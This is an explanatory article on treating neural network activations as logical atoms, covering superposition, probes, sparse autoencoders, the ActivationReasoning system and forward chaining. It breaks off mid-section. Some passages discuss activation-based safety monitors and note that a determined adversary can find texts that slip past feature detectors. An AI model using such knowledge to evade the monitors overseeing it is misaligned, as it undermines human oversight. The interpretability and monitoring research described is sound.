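# Logical reasoning over neural network activations: methods and limits

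## Activations, concepts and propositional logic

Logical reasoning over neural network activations is a family of methods that treat patterns inside a trained network as true-or-false statements and combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". Most of the work is on language models, which continue a text, and vision models, which classify or describe images. A typical statement is "the text at this point is about a bridge". A researcher finds the pattern of numbers that goes with bridges, decides how strong it must be for the statement to count as true, and can then use "Bridge" in a logical formula.

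A formula over named concepts can explain an output in words that a person can check. A safety team can use the formula to monitor a model and raise an alarm when a forbidden combination of concepts appears. An operator can also control the model by changing its activations so that the output agrees with the formula.

### From tokens to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, has 42 layers. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token or, in a vision model, for one region of the image.

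Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does its work in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as follows, where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the activations that layer $\ell$ receives:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The attention block, Attn, carries information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens up to that point and adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The classic nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and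 leaves other numbers unchanged. In a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, the activation at "Bridge" starts as the vector for that word alone, and attention can then add information from "Golden" and "Gate".

Both blocks add their output to the activation, so the activation at any layer is the starting vector plus all contributions so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns each position's activation into a score for every possible next token.

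### Directions and superposition

Some neurons, which are single entries of the activation, are large for one concept, such as bridges, and near zero otherwise. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, so researchers have turned to directions, meaning particular mixtures of all the entries. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recall an early hint from word vectors, the finding that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed direction in the space.

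The linear representation hypothesis extends this to concepts in general. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j} \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which property $j$ holds of the input $x$, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. An activation can lie far along many directions at once: *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) has the example of "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn".

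Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them that way. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which counts against the strong version. How well a linear detector works also depends on the choice of concept. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear detectors for white and black stones reached only 62–75% accuracy. Detectors that classified the same stones as "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

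A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more concepts than that, some of the directions have to overlap. This is superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the idea its present form. The overlaps can be small, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. They still have a cost, which Shi and colleagues make explicit. If $f_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ in the activation, then measuring the activation along a readout direction $v_i$ gives

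$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

plus any noise. The first term is the signal. The sum is cross-talk from every other concept that happens to be present.

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) gives an example with five concepts, each represented by a direction in a plane, with the directions spaced 72° apart. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, so when concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the measurement along direction 1 is 1.31. When concepts 2 and 5 are present at the same strength and concept 1 is absent, the measurement is 0.62. When concepts 1 and 3 are present, it is 0.19. No single threshold classifies both of the last two cases correctly, because the measurement is higher in the case where concept 1 is absent.

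Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which lets directions overlap much less. Among $d$ directions of unit length in $m$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$, or about 0.016 for a million directions in 4,000 dimensions. The scheme also relies on sparsity, because cross-talk stays low when only a few concepts are present on any given input.

That assumption is less safe for conjunctions, which involve several concepts present at once. Shi and colleagues give an example with three concept directions in a plane, 120° apart. A ReLU readout recovers any one concept exactly when it is present alone. If all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish "all three" from "none". This example is extreme, but the number of concepts present at once also affects how wide a realistic layer must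 be. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from reading them linearly. In the results that Shi and colleagues collect, recovering any $k$ concepts present together with one linear map requires a width that grows roughly with $k^2$. Slower methods that search for a sparse solution require a width that grows roughly with $k$. In both cases, the total number of stored concepts can still be exponential in the width.

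### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A concept detector is a function that maps an activation to a score for a named concept. The simplest kind is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects activations, labels each one (for example, "bridge" or "no bridge"), and fits a vector $v$ and a number $b$ so that $v \cdot h + b$ is high for the first group and low for the second. Levine gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". A probe on the activation at the last token predicts whether the subject is plural. Adding a suitable vector to that activation, which researchers call steering, raises the probability of "are" relative to "is". The detection and steering vectors are separate objects, and deriving one from the other requires further assumptions.

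A successful probe doesn't establish that a network uses the property the probe detects. Shi and colleagues point out that linear probes can read broad families of properties even from networks with random, untrained weights, so a probe may pick up something that the trained computation never uses. They also describe an experiment on single neurons that respond to French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, even though the larger model's neuron detects French well enough. A failed linear probe doesn't establish that a concept is absent, either. If two rare concepts share one dimension and point in opposite directions, a linear readout explains at most half the variance of either, while a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly.

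Probes need a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without one: it is a second, small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, give an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(h) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

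The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and each column is a direction. In Gemma Scope the function $\sigma$ passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that entry, and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \|f(h)\|_0$$

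where the first term measures the reconstruction error, the second counts the non-zero entries, and $\lambda$ fixes how much error is worth accepting to save one entry. The SAEs in the collection have between about 16,400 and about a million entries. Lieberum and colleagues call these entries latents, to keep them apart from whatever features the language model itself may have.

Afterwards, a person or another model labels a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. When researchers increased its activation, the model produced text about the bridge.

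The pressure towards few active latents favours using one latent for a combination over using two for its parts. A specialised Golden Gate Bridge latent may therefore replace the general Bridge latent, but only in texts that mention the Golden Gate. Shi and colleagues discuss this effect as absorption. A program that checked only the Bridge latent would fail to detect the bridge in those texts.

### Propositional logic

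Propositional logic deals with statements that are true or false. An atom is a statement without logical parts. Here the atoms come from concept detectors, so Bridge is true when the bridge detector's score passes its threshold. Four connectives combine statements into compounds. The truth of a compound depends only on the truth of its parts, so a table with one row for each combination of truth values defines each connective completely.

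| A | B | ¬A (not) | A ∧ B (and) | A ∨ B (or) | A → B (if-then) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

The last column tends to surprise newcomers. An if-then statement is false only when its condition holds and its consequence fails, and it involves no claim about causes. A useful example comes from Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, a system that applies user-defined rules to concepts detected in a language model:

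Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge

Four atoms allow sixteen combinations of true and false. The rule is false only when the first three atoms are true and the fourth is false. It is trivially true for a cake recipe, because the first three atoms are not all true there.

An inference is valid if no combination of truth values makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. When the premises are the rule and its three conditions, only one of the sixteen combinations makes them all true. Golden Gate Bridge is true in that combination, so the inference to Golden Gate Bridge is valid. The reverse inference, from the rule and Golden Gate Bridge to Bridge, is invalid. A program needs a second rule, Golden Gate Bridge → Bridge, to draw that conclusion, although anyone who knows the city would accept it.

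Standard propositional logic is sound, meaning that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. Soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true. For a text about the Bay Bridge, which runs from San Francisco to Oakland, all three of the rule's conditions are true and the inference is valid, but the conclusion is wrong because the rule itself is a false premise. A detector that responds to a dental bridge introduces another kind of false premise, and valid inference will pass that error on too.

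### Three meanings of "logic in activation space"

Researchers use "logic" for quite different things in this field, and the differences affect what counts as evidence.

ActivationReasoning runs its logic in an ordinary program outside the network. Detectors turn activations into atoms, so that a score of 0.9 for Bridge at the fifteenth token becomes "true". The program applies the rule and adds Golden Gate Bridge to the list of true statements. Helff and colleagues stress that this works even if no SAE feature encodes the Golden Gate Bridge. The inference is as exact as in any other program, and it requires only that the three conditions be readable from the network's activations.

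Another line of work combines concepts using vector or matrix operations that imitate the logical connectives. The simplest candidate is addition. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the linear representation hypothesis by giving each concept a vector and treating the activation as the sum of these vectors, so the sum of the Bridge, San Francisco and USA vectors represents the presence of all three. Addition is an imperfect match for "and", because Bridge ∧ Bridge equals Bridge, but adding the Bridge vector to itself doubles its length. Conceptors, which are matrices computed from sets of activations, have their own versions of "and", "or" and "not". For each such operation, one has to check which laws of logic still hold.

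The network may also compute the conjunction itself. If the inputs $b$, $s$ and $u$ are each 1 when Bridge, San Francisco and USA are present and 0 when they are not, a single neuron that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(b + s + u - 2)$ gives 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Networks can compute many such functions with shared neurons, but this takes a wider network than representing the outputs does. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that, for certain families of true-or-false tasks, about $\log n$ dimensions are enough to represent $n$ outputs, but a network of width $m$ and fixed depth can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ of them.

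To show that a real model contains such a conjunction, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network's computation whose components jointly produce a behaviour. They then test it by intervening on the concepts involved. If the model combines the three concepts, suppressing the San Francisco concept should weaken the Golden Gate Bridge concept. Barez and colleagues warn that even a confirmed circuit may be only one of several pathways to the same behaviour. Accurate predictions from the outside rule don't show that the model contains the conjunction, because the model could identify the bridge from the words "Golden Gate" alone.

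## When a concept counts as true

A rule such as Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge needs conditions that are either true or false, but an activation is a list of real numbers. ActivationReasoning (Helff et al.) converts activations into truth values with a concept dictionary. Each entry has a name, a function that turns the SAE's output at a token into a score, and a threshold. Only the function and threshold determine whether "Bridge" is true. The name is for human readers, and changing it would not affect the program.

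### Three ways to compute a score

A researcher can assign SAE features to concepts by hand, but Helff and colleagues mostly choose them with labelled data. If $l_{t,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ at token $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 for tokens that carry the label "bridge" and 0 for the rest, they compute for every feature the difference between two averages:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[\,l_{t,i} \mid y_t = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,l_{t,i} \mid y_t = 0\,]$$

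The simplest representation of a concept is the single feature with the largest difference, and that feature's value is the score. In the multi-feature representation, the score is a weighted average of the $k$ features with the largest differences, $a(c,t) = \sum_i w_i\, l_{t,i}$, where the weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and sum to one. The relational representation is a shallow decision tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to feature values and outputs a probability that the concept is present.

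An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. The weighted score is 0.6 times the Bridges feature plus 0.4 times the Golden Gate feature.

| Text | Really a bridge? | Bridges | Golden Gate | Dentistry | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bridge over the Elbe | yes | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| the Golden Gate Bridge | yes | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| a tunnel under the river | no | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
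| a ferry across the bay | no | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| a dental bridge | no | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The Bridges feature is zero for the Golden Gate Bridge because of absorption, so with that feature alone, the bridge scores lower than the ferry. The weighted score puts both real bridges above the tunnel and the ferry, but the dental bridge still scores highest. Other weights wouldn't fix this, because they can't be negative, and adding the Dentistry feature could only raise the dental bridge's score further.

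A tree can fix this by returning "no" if Dentistry exceeds 0.5 and otherwise returning "yes" if Bridges or Golden Gate exceeds 0.5. This classifies all five texts correctly, but it also means that the "atom" contains its own formula, roughly ¬Dentistry ∧ (Bridges ∨ Golden Gate). A learning algorithm picks this inner formula from examples, and the rules that a person writes later can use only its result.

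### Choosing the threshold

When labels are available, Helff and colleagues pick the threshold that gives the highest balanced accuracy on them:

$$\tau_c \in \arg\max_{\tau \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{TPR}_c(\tau) + \mathrm{TNR}_c(\tau)\big)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of labelled tokens that score at least $\tau$, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other tokens that score below $\tau$. In the table, the best threshold for the Bridges feature alone accepts one of the two real bridges and rejects two of the three other texts, for a balanced accuracy of ½(1/2 + 2/3), or 58%. A threshold of 0.32 on the weighted score accepts both bridges and still rejects two of the three other texts, which gives 83%. The tree reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

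Plain accuracy would be a poor guide for rare concepts, since a detector that never fired would be right nearly all the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving equal weight to tokens with the concept and tokens without it, as groups, but a detector that scores well on it can still produce mostly false detections. Suppose a detector accepts 90% of bridge tokens and rejects 90% of all others, and one token in a thousand is about a bridge. In a thousand tokens there will be about one correct detection and a hundred false ones, so more than 99% of the tokens for which "Bridge" counts as true are not about a bridge. Someone who wants to monitor ordinary text would probably need a much higher threshold than the one chosen using balanced accuracy.

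The threshold also discards the size of the score. With a threshold of 0.32, scores of 0.33 and 0.9 both become "true", so the rule engine handles them identically. Helff and colleagues suggest probabilistic logic as an extension. In the manual setting, their default threshold is zero, so any positive activation makes the atom true.

The details of the representation can matter more than the threshold. Helff and colleagues varied these details with Gemma 2 9B on the one-step questions in PrOntoQA, a benchmark of true-or-false deduction questions. Exact-match accuracy was 38% with three features per concept, 59% with five, 94% with seven and 82% with eleven. The system keeps only the strongest few features at each token before it computes any score. Accuracy was 81% when it kept one feature, 94% with two and 66% with three. Helff and colleagues describe performance as stable across a broad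 range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The automatically chosen threshold and a hand-set value of 14 (SAE activations are not confined to the range from 0 to 1) gave almost the same accuracy.

### One token or the whole text

A concept such as Bridge usually belongs to particular words. Sarcasm may belong to no single word, since it comes from the sentence as a whole. ActivationReasoning therefore computes evidence at two levels:

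$$A_{\mathrm{local}}[c,t] = \max\big(a(c,t) - \tau_c,\ 0\big), \qquad A_{\mathrm{global}}[c] = \max\big(\operatorname{mean}_t a(c,t) - \tau_c,\ 0\big)$$

The mean is the default, and other ways of pooling the tokens are possible. Any positive value makes the corresponding atom true.

A concept can be true at one token but false for the text as a whole. If one token in a twenty-token sentence scores 0.8 for Bridge and the rest score zero, the mean is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.32, Bridge is true at that token and false for the sentence. The same mention of the bridge in a longer text would give an even lower mean.

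If the token level and the sequence level share a threshold, the sequence level never detects a concept that the token level has missed, because a mean can exceed the threshold only if at least one token does. Averaging helps when the sequence level has its own threshold, chosen to fit the averages. Suppose every token of a sarcastic sentence scores 0.2 for sarcasm, while an ordinary sentence has one stray token at 0.4 and nineteen at zero. No token-level threshold detects only the sarcastic sentence, because the highest score is in the ordinary one. The averages are 0.2 and 0.02, so a sequence-level threshold of 0.1 separates the two sentences.

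Pooling also affects what a rule means. In Helff and colleagues' formal semantics, each concept has a separate true-or-false variable at each token. "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, USA" activates the three base concepts at different tokens, so no single token satisfies all three conditions of the rule. The rule has to mean that each concept occurs somewhere in the text. That is harmless in a short sentence, but in a long document the three mentions may be unrelated.

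### Detecting harmful content and similes

The most direct evidence on atoms comes from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with labels for fourteen kinds of harm. Helff and colleagues used about 3,700 examples to build the concepts for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, and 3,000 to test them. Their rules have one step each, from a category to a verdict, such as Terrorism → Unsafe. The verdict can therefore be no better than the detector behind it, and the test measures detection rather than reasoning. These are the balanced accuracies overall and for six of the categories:

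| Category | Base SAE | One feature | Weighted set | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57.9% | 73.4% | 79.2% | 83.0% |
| Child abuse | 57.4% | 91.3% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Terrorism | 52.2% | 52.2% | 72.4% | 86.0% |
| Self-harm | 73.6% | 79.5% | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Hate | 52.9% | 74.8% | 79.7% | 70.7% |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 51.2% | 59.3% | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Misinformation | 50.7% | 51.2% | 51.1% | 62.0% |

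The base SAE also uses one feature per category, the one with the highest activation on the training examples. So the 15.5-point gain in the next column, more than half of the total improvement, comes from a better choice of feature and threshold, without combining any concepts.

Trees do best overall, and they make a large difference for terrorism. For hate, however, the tree does nine points worse than the weighted set, even though Helff and colleagues use hate to explain why trees are needed. They argue that a detector should respond to slurs and demeaning stereotypes but ignore educational mentions of the same words. Detection of misinformation is close to guessing without a tree and reaches only 62% with one. Helff and colleagues conclude that the SAE has no feature that matches misinformation well, and that their method can't be better than the features it starts from. A further possible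 reason is that misinformation depends on whether a claim is true, and a false claim about vaccines can use the same words as a correct one.

Errors also add up when several categories lead to the same verdict. If fourteen detectors each independently raised a false alarm on 5% of harmless texts, about half of all harmless texts would trigger at least one detector.

The second test, of indirect descriptions, uses Rail2Country, a dataset Helff and colleagues built in which a program must identify a country from the colours of a train's cars. One version names the colours, and the other uses similes, such as "painted like a tomato" for red. When the colours were named, the base SAE detected 95% of them in Llama and 75% in Gemma, and the weighted sets detected all of them in both models. With similes, the base SAE detected none in either model, while the weighted sets detected 93.0% in Llama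 and 91.2% in Gemma.

That difference is impressive because the word "red" never appears, and it suggests that the activation at "tomato" contains some trace of the colour, spread over several features. The average hides an odd failure in Gemma, where "like a banana" reached only 12%, against 81% in Llama. Every simile for red reached 100% in both models. The results cover ten similes, and Helff and colleagues chose the detection features on validation data. If those data contained the same similes, the test is weaker evidence about new descriptions.

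### Denied, quoted and ambiguous concepts

The sentence "There is no bridge across the strait" is about a bridge, so a bridge detector may well respond to it. The atom Bridge is then correctly true if it means "the text is about a bridge", but wrong if it means "there is a bridge". The score is the same under both readings, and a rule written for one will give bad results with the other. This matters for safety rules because a refusal is often about the same thing as the harmful answer. For example, one BeaverTails response labelled as a privacy violation gives an actor's home address, and a refusal would name the same person and the same kind of information.

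The reasoning benchmarks barely test how detectors handle negation. In PrOntoQA and in ProverQA, a similar benchmark with more natural language, the logic program receives the background facts as ready-made formulas. "Snuggles does not assist during hunts" arrives already negated, so no detector has to identify the negation. The questions can also contain negations, but Helff and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for those. A researcher could train another detector for negation, but "there is no tunnel, only a bridge" contains both a negation and a bridge, and two separate atoms can't represent which noun is negated.

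Quotation causes a related problem. The sentence "'Bridge' has six letters" mentions the word without being about any bridge. Logicians distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, but a detector uses only the activation, which may differ little between the two cases. The hate example excludes educational mentions to address this problem, but the BeaverTails result shows that doing so doesn't always help.

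A feature with two meanings can cause errors when its label names only one of them. Suppose a feature labeled Bridge responds equally to river crossings and dental work. An atom built on it is true exactly when either comes up, and such an atom is valid in logic. But someone who writes Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge means only river crossings, so the rule will be false for a dentist's website in San Francisco. If the two meanings produce the same scores, no threshold can separate them. Separating them requires a second feature that responds differently to each, such as Dentistry in the table above.

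### "Not detected" and "false"

In ActivationReasoning, an atom is true if and only if the system detects the concept, so the truth table for "not" makes ¬Bridge true whenever the detector stays below its threshold. This can happen because the text has nothing to do with bridges, because it describes one in words that the detector misses, or because other features were stronger. In the PrOntoQA experiments with Llama, the system kept only the two strongest of about 262,000 features at each token, so a concept whose feature ranked third had a score of zero.

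The effect of missing a concept depends on whether the rule negates it. If the program misses San Francisco in the bridge rule, it fails to draw a conclusion. Missing a negated concept is more dangerous. Under the rule Slur ∧ ¬Educational → Hate, a program that detects Slur but misses Educational treats ¬Educational as true and derives Hate.

The closed-world assumption treats everything unknown as false. It suits a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but works poorly for ordinary text, which leaves most things unsaid. In one ProverQA problem, Karina will receive rewards if she finds rare mushrooms or assists during hunts, but nothing establishes that she does either. The correct answer to whether she receives rewards is "uncertain", whereas the closed-world assumption would give "false".

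One remedy is to use two atoms, such as "the text affirms a bridge" and "the text denies a bridge", with a detector for each. If neither is true, the question stays open. If both are true, the text may be contradictory or one detector may be wrong. Another remedy is to use two thresholds and leave the scores between them undecided. That helps with borderline scores, but even a score of zero shows at most that the text isn't about bridges, and is no evidence that a city has no bridges. Researchers have also looked for "truth directions", which are supposed to separate statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false, but this is a different task from detecting a topic.

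### Are SAE features good atoms?

Absorption is the most concrete reason for doubt. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the training objective rewards absorption when one concept is a special case of another. Suppose the activation is $f_1$ for an ordinary bridge and $f_1 + f_2$ for the Golden Gate Bridge. An SAE can reconstruct the second perfectly with two active features, one for each direction, or with a single specialised feature in the direction $f_1 + f_2$. The proof shows that as absorption increases from none to complete, the reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity penalty falls, provided that the special case occurs.

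A logic program can restore the missing atom with the rule Golden Gate Bridge → Bridge, or with a weighted set that includes both features. But either repair requires someone to know that the specialised feature exists, and a large SAE may have many such features for different bridges.

A second objection is that SAE features may not be natural units. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that features often capture only fragments of a concept, and they cite *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025). Units are canonical, roughly, if every good SAE for a model finds the same ones. If they aren't canonical, "Bridge" may be one feature in one SAE and several in another, and replacing the SAE can change which texts make the atom true. Propositional logic works with any atoms that have definite truth values, canonical or not, and a researcher can refit the features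 and threshold to the same labelled texts after changing the SAE. But the labels then determine the atom's meaning, and it is unclear what the SAE contributes.

Peng and colleagues (2025) give their advice in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Anyone who writes a rule about bridges already knows the concept and could train a detector directly on the activations. GAVEL, a system that monitors models with Boolean rules, uses trained detectors. Helff and colleagues reply that any method that extracts interpretable concepts could replace SAEs in their framework. That is a fair defence of the framework, but in making it they concede the point about SAEs. Their BeaverTails comparison doesn't include a probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels, so it can't show whether the SAE improves detection. The SAE may still be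 useful because a person can inspect the features that a tree tests.

The most detailed criticism concerns reasoning, a more abstract concept than bridges. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seem to detect reasoning. Earlier work had found such features by comparing texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with texts that don't. Those texts also differ in vocabulary, since worked solutions are full of words like "wait" and "let", and a feature might respond to the words alone. Ma and colleagues therefore require a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on ordinary text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and to stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

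They give a theoretical reason to expect trouble. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation is $a v_1 + b g$, where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of its features. The best response to such a penalty is to shrink every feature by $\lambda/2$ and set those smaller than that to zero. The cue is one large number and survives. The variation consists of many small numbers, and most of them disappear. The expected share of its energy (its squared length) that remains is at most

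$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a hundred directions of variation, $u$ is 2.5 and at most 1.4% of the energy remains, while the cue keeps 56%. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments because it leaves out how real SAEs train.

Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they ranked the features by how well they separated reasoning from general web text and kept the top hundred. They measured this separation with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words or short phrases most strongly associated with each feature. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, with a $d$ of at least 0.2. That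 range includes small effects, and each feature was classified by its strongest result among several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive finding more likely. In the fourteen main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8.

The features that passed this test then underwent a harder one. In up to ten rounds per feature, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature responded to, wrote non-reasoning texts to activate it, and paraphrased reasoning texts so they would no longer activate it. A non-reasoning text succeeded if it raised activation to at least half of the feature's highest value on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase succeeded if activation fell below 5% of that value. None of the 248 features tested in the main combinations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break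 down" or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

A result of zero out of 248 is striking, but the standard is very demanding. Even a useful bridge feature might fail it by activating on "dental bridge" and missing "the span across the strait". A failure shows that a determined adversary can find exceptions, but it doesn't show how often they occur in normal text. Such exceptions are a serious weakness in a monitor that people will try to evade, though they may hardly matter in a program that sorts news articles.

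A feature that responds to surface cues can still affect the model's output. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% respectively. They report "minimal changes" in their abstract, but that description fits only the third result.

The study also tested features one at a time, and Ma and colleagues say that information about reasoning could still be spread over many features. Weighted sets and trees are meant to use such information, and the improvement on BeaverTails from 73.4% to 83.0% suggests that it exists for at least some concepts. Both tests would also work on these larger detectors. The similes in Rail2Country are a mild version of the paraphrase test, and the weighted sets mostly passed it. The natural counterpart for BeaverTails would be to insert words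 typical of a harm category into harmless text.

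## Deriving conclusions from detected concepts

ActivationReasoning collects the detectors' scores in an activation matrix with one row per concept and one column per token. It then applies the user's rules to the atoms the detectors marked as true, using ordinary deduction, and adds the conclusions to the matrix. Helff and colleagues call the result the enriched matrix.

### Forward chaining

The inference method is forward chaining. Let $S_0$ be the set of atoms that the detectors supply and $L$ the set of rules. Each round adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in the set already:

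$$S_{i+1} = S_i \cup \{\, q : (p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge p_k \to q) \in L \ \text{ and } \ p_1, \dots, p_k \in S_i \,\}$$

The program stops at a fixed point, when a round adds no new conclusions. It always reaches one because the rules contain only finitely many conclusions. With the bridge rule, the first round adds Golden Gate Bridge and the second adds nothing.

A longer example comes from PrOntoQA, which uses invented categories so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. The background consists of 25 sentences, such as "Each lempus is a vumpus" and "Alex is a lempus", and the task is to decide whether "Alex is not fast" is true. ActivationReasoning receives the background as rules. Even the facts about Alex are rules, alex → dumpus and alex → lempus, so the program can start from the single atom alex, which a detector reads from the question. The 24 rules that Helff and colleagues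 print then lead to these conclusions:

| Round | New conclusions |
|---|---|
| 1 | dumpus, lempus |
| 2 | lorpus, ¬dull, orange, rompus, vumpus |
| 3 | muffled, shumpus, snowy, tumpus |
| 4 | impus, jompus, mean, shy |
| 5 | sterpus, zumpus, ¬temperate, transparent |
| 6 | brimpus, wumpus, ¬fast, wooden |
| 7 | floral |
| 8 | none |

The answer comes from one path: alex → lempus → vumpus → shumpus → impus → zumpus → ¬fast. Since ¬fast agrees with the statement, the correct answer is "true". Forward chaining also derives 18 conclusions that the answer doesn't use, because it applies every rule whose conditions are met, regardless of the question.

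Each step applies modus ponens, the valid inference from p and p → q to q. An auditor can trace any conclusion back through the rules that produced it, but errors also spread through those rules. A false detection of wumpus leads the program to add one unsupported conclusion, floral, while a false detection of lempus leads it to add twenty.

### Valid conclusions that forward chaining misses

One background sentence, "Every numpus is fast", has no counterpart among the printed rules. It doesn't affect the question about Alex, but it illustrates a gap in the method. Suppose a user adds the rule numpus → fast. Since Alex isn't fast, it follows that Alex is not a numpus. Forward chaining doesn't draw this conclusion because it applies rules only from condition to consequence. It lacks modus tollens, the inference from p → q and ¬q to ¬p. The program would therefore derive neither numpus nor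 ¬numpus about Alex.

The user can close this gap by adding the contrapositive of each rule, here ¬fast → ¬numpus, but this doesn't help with reasoning by cases. In the ProverQA problem about Karina, she receives rewards if she finds rare mushrooms or assists during hunts. Suppose the text stated only that she does one or the other. She would receive rewards either way, but a program that stores only individual atoms would store neither "finds mushrooms" nor "assists", so it would never apply the rule.

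In Helff and colleagues' formal definition of the system, a new atom holds if it follows logically from the rules and the detected atoms. The system's algorithm, forward chaining, finds every such atom as long as the rules contain no negation and each has a single atom as its conclusion. With negation or "either-or" facts, it finds only some of them.

This matters for ProverQA, where the possible answers are "true", "false" and "uncertain". A program that answers "uncertain" whenever it has derived neither a statement nor its negation will be wrong on every problem that requires modus tollens or reasoning by cases. That might explain part of the drop in accuracy from about 91% on medium problems to 70% on hard ones. Counting the wrong "uncertain" answers would test this, but Helff and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

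Negated conditions cause a different problem, because the program may apply a rule before it has derived the concept that the rule negates. For example, a program might apply the rules Slur ∧ ¬Educational → Hate and Dictionary → Educational to a dictionary entry for a slur. If the detectors find Slur and Dictionary but miss Educational, the program treats Educational as false and derives both Hate and Educational in the first round. Hate then stays on the list although one of its conditions no longer holds. Logic programmers usually avoid this by sorting rules into layers, so that the program derives everything it can about Educational before it applies any rule containing ¬Educational. The problem doesn't arise in the PrOntoQA example, because its rules contain negation only in their conclusions.

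### Contradictory conclusions

Suppose a noisy detector reports numpus as well as alex, and the program includes numpus → fast. Forward chaining derives fast in the first round and ¬fast in the sixth, and keeps both conclusions.

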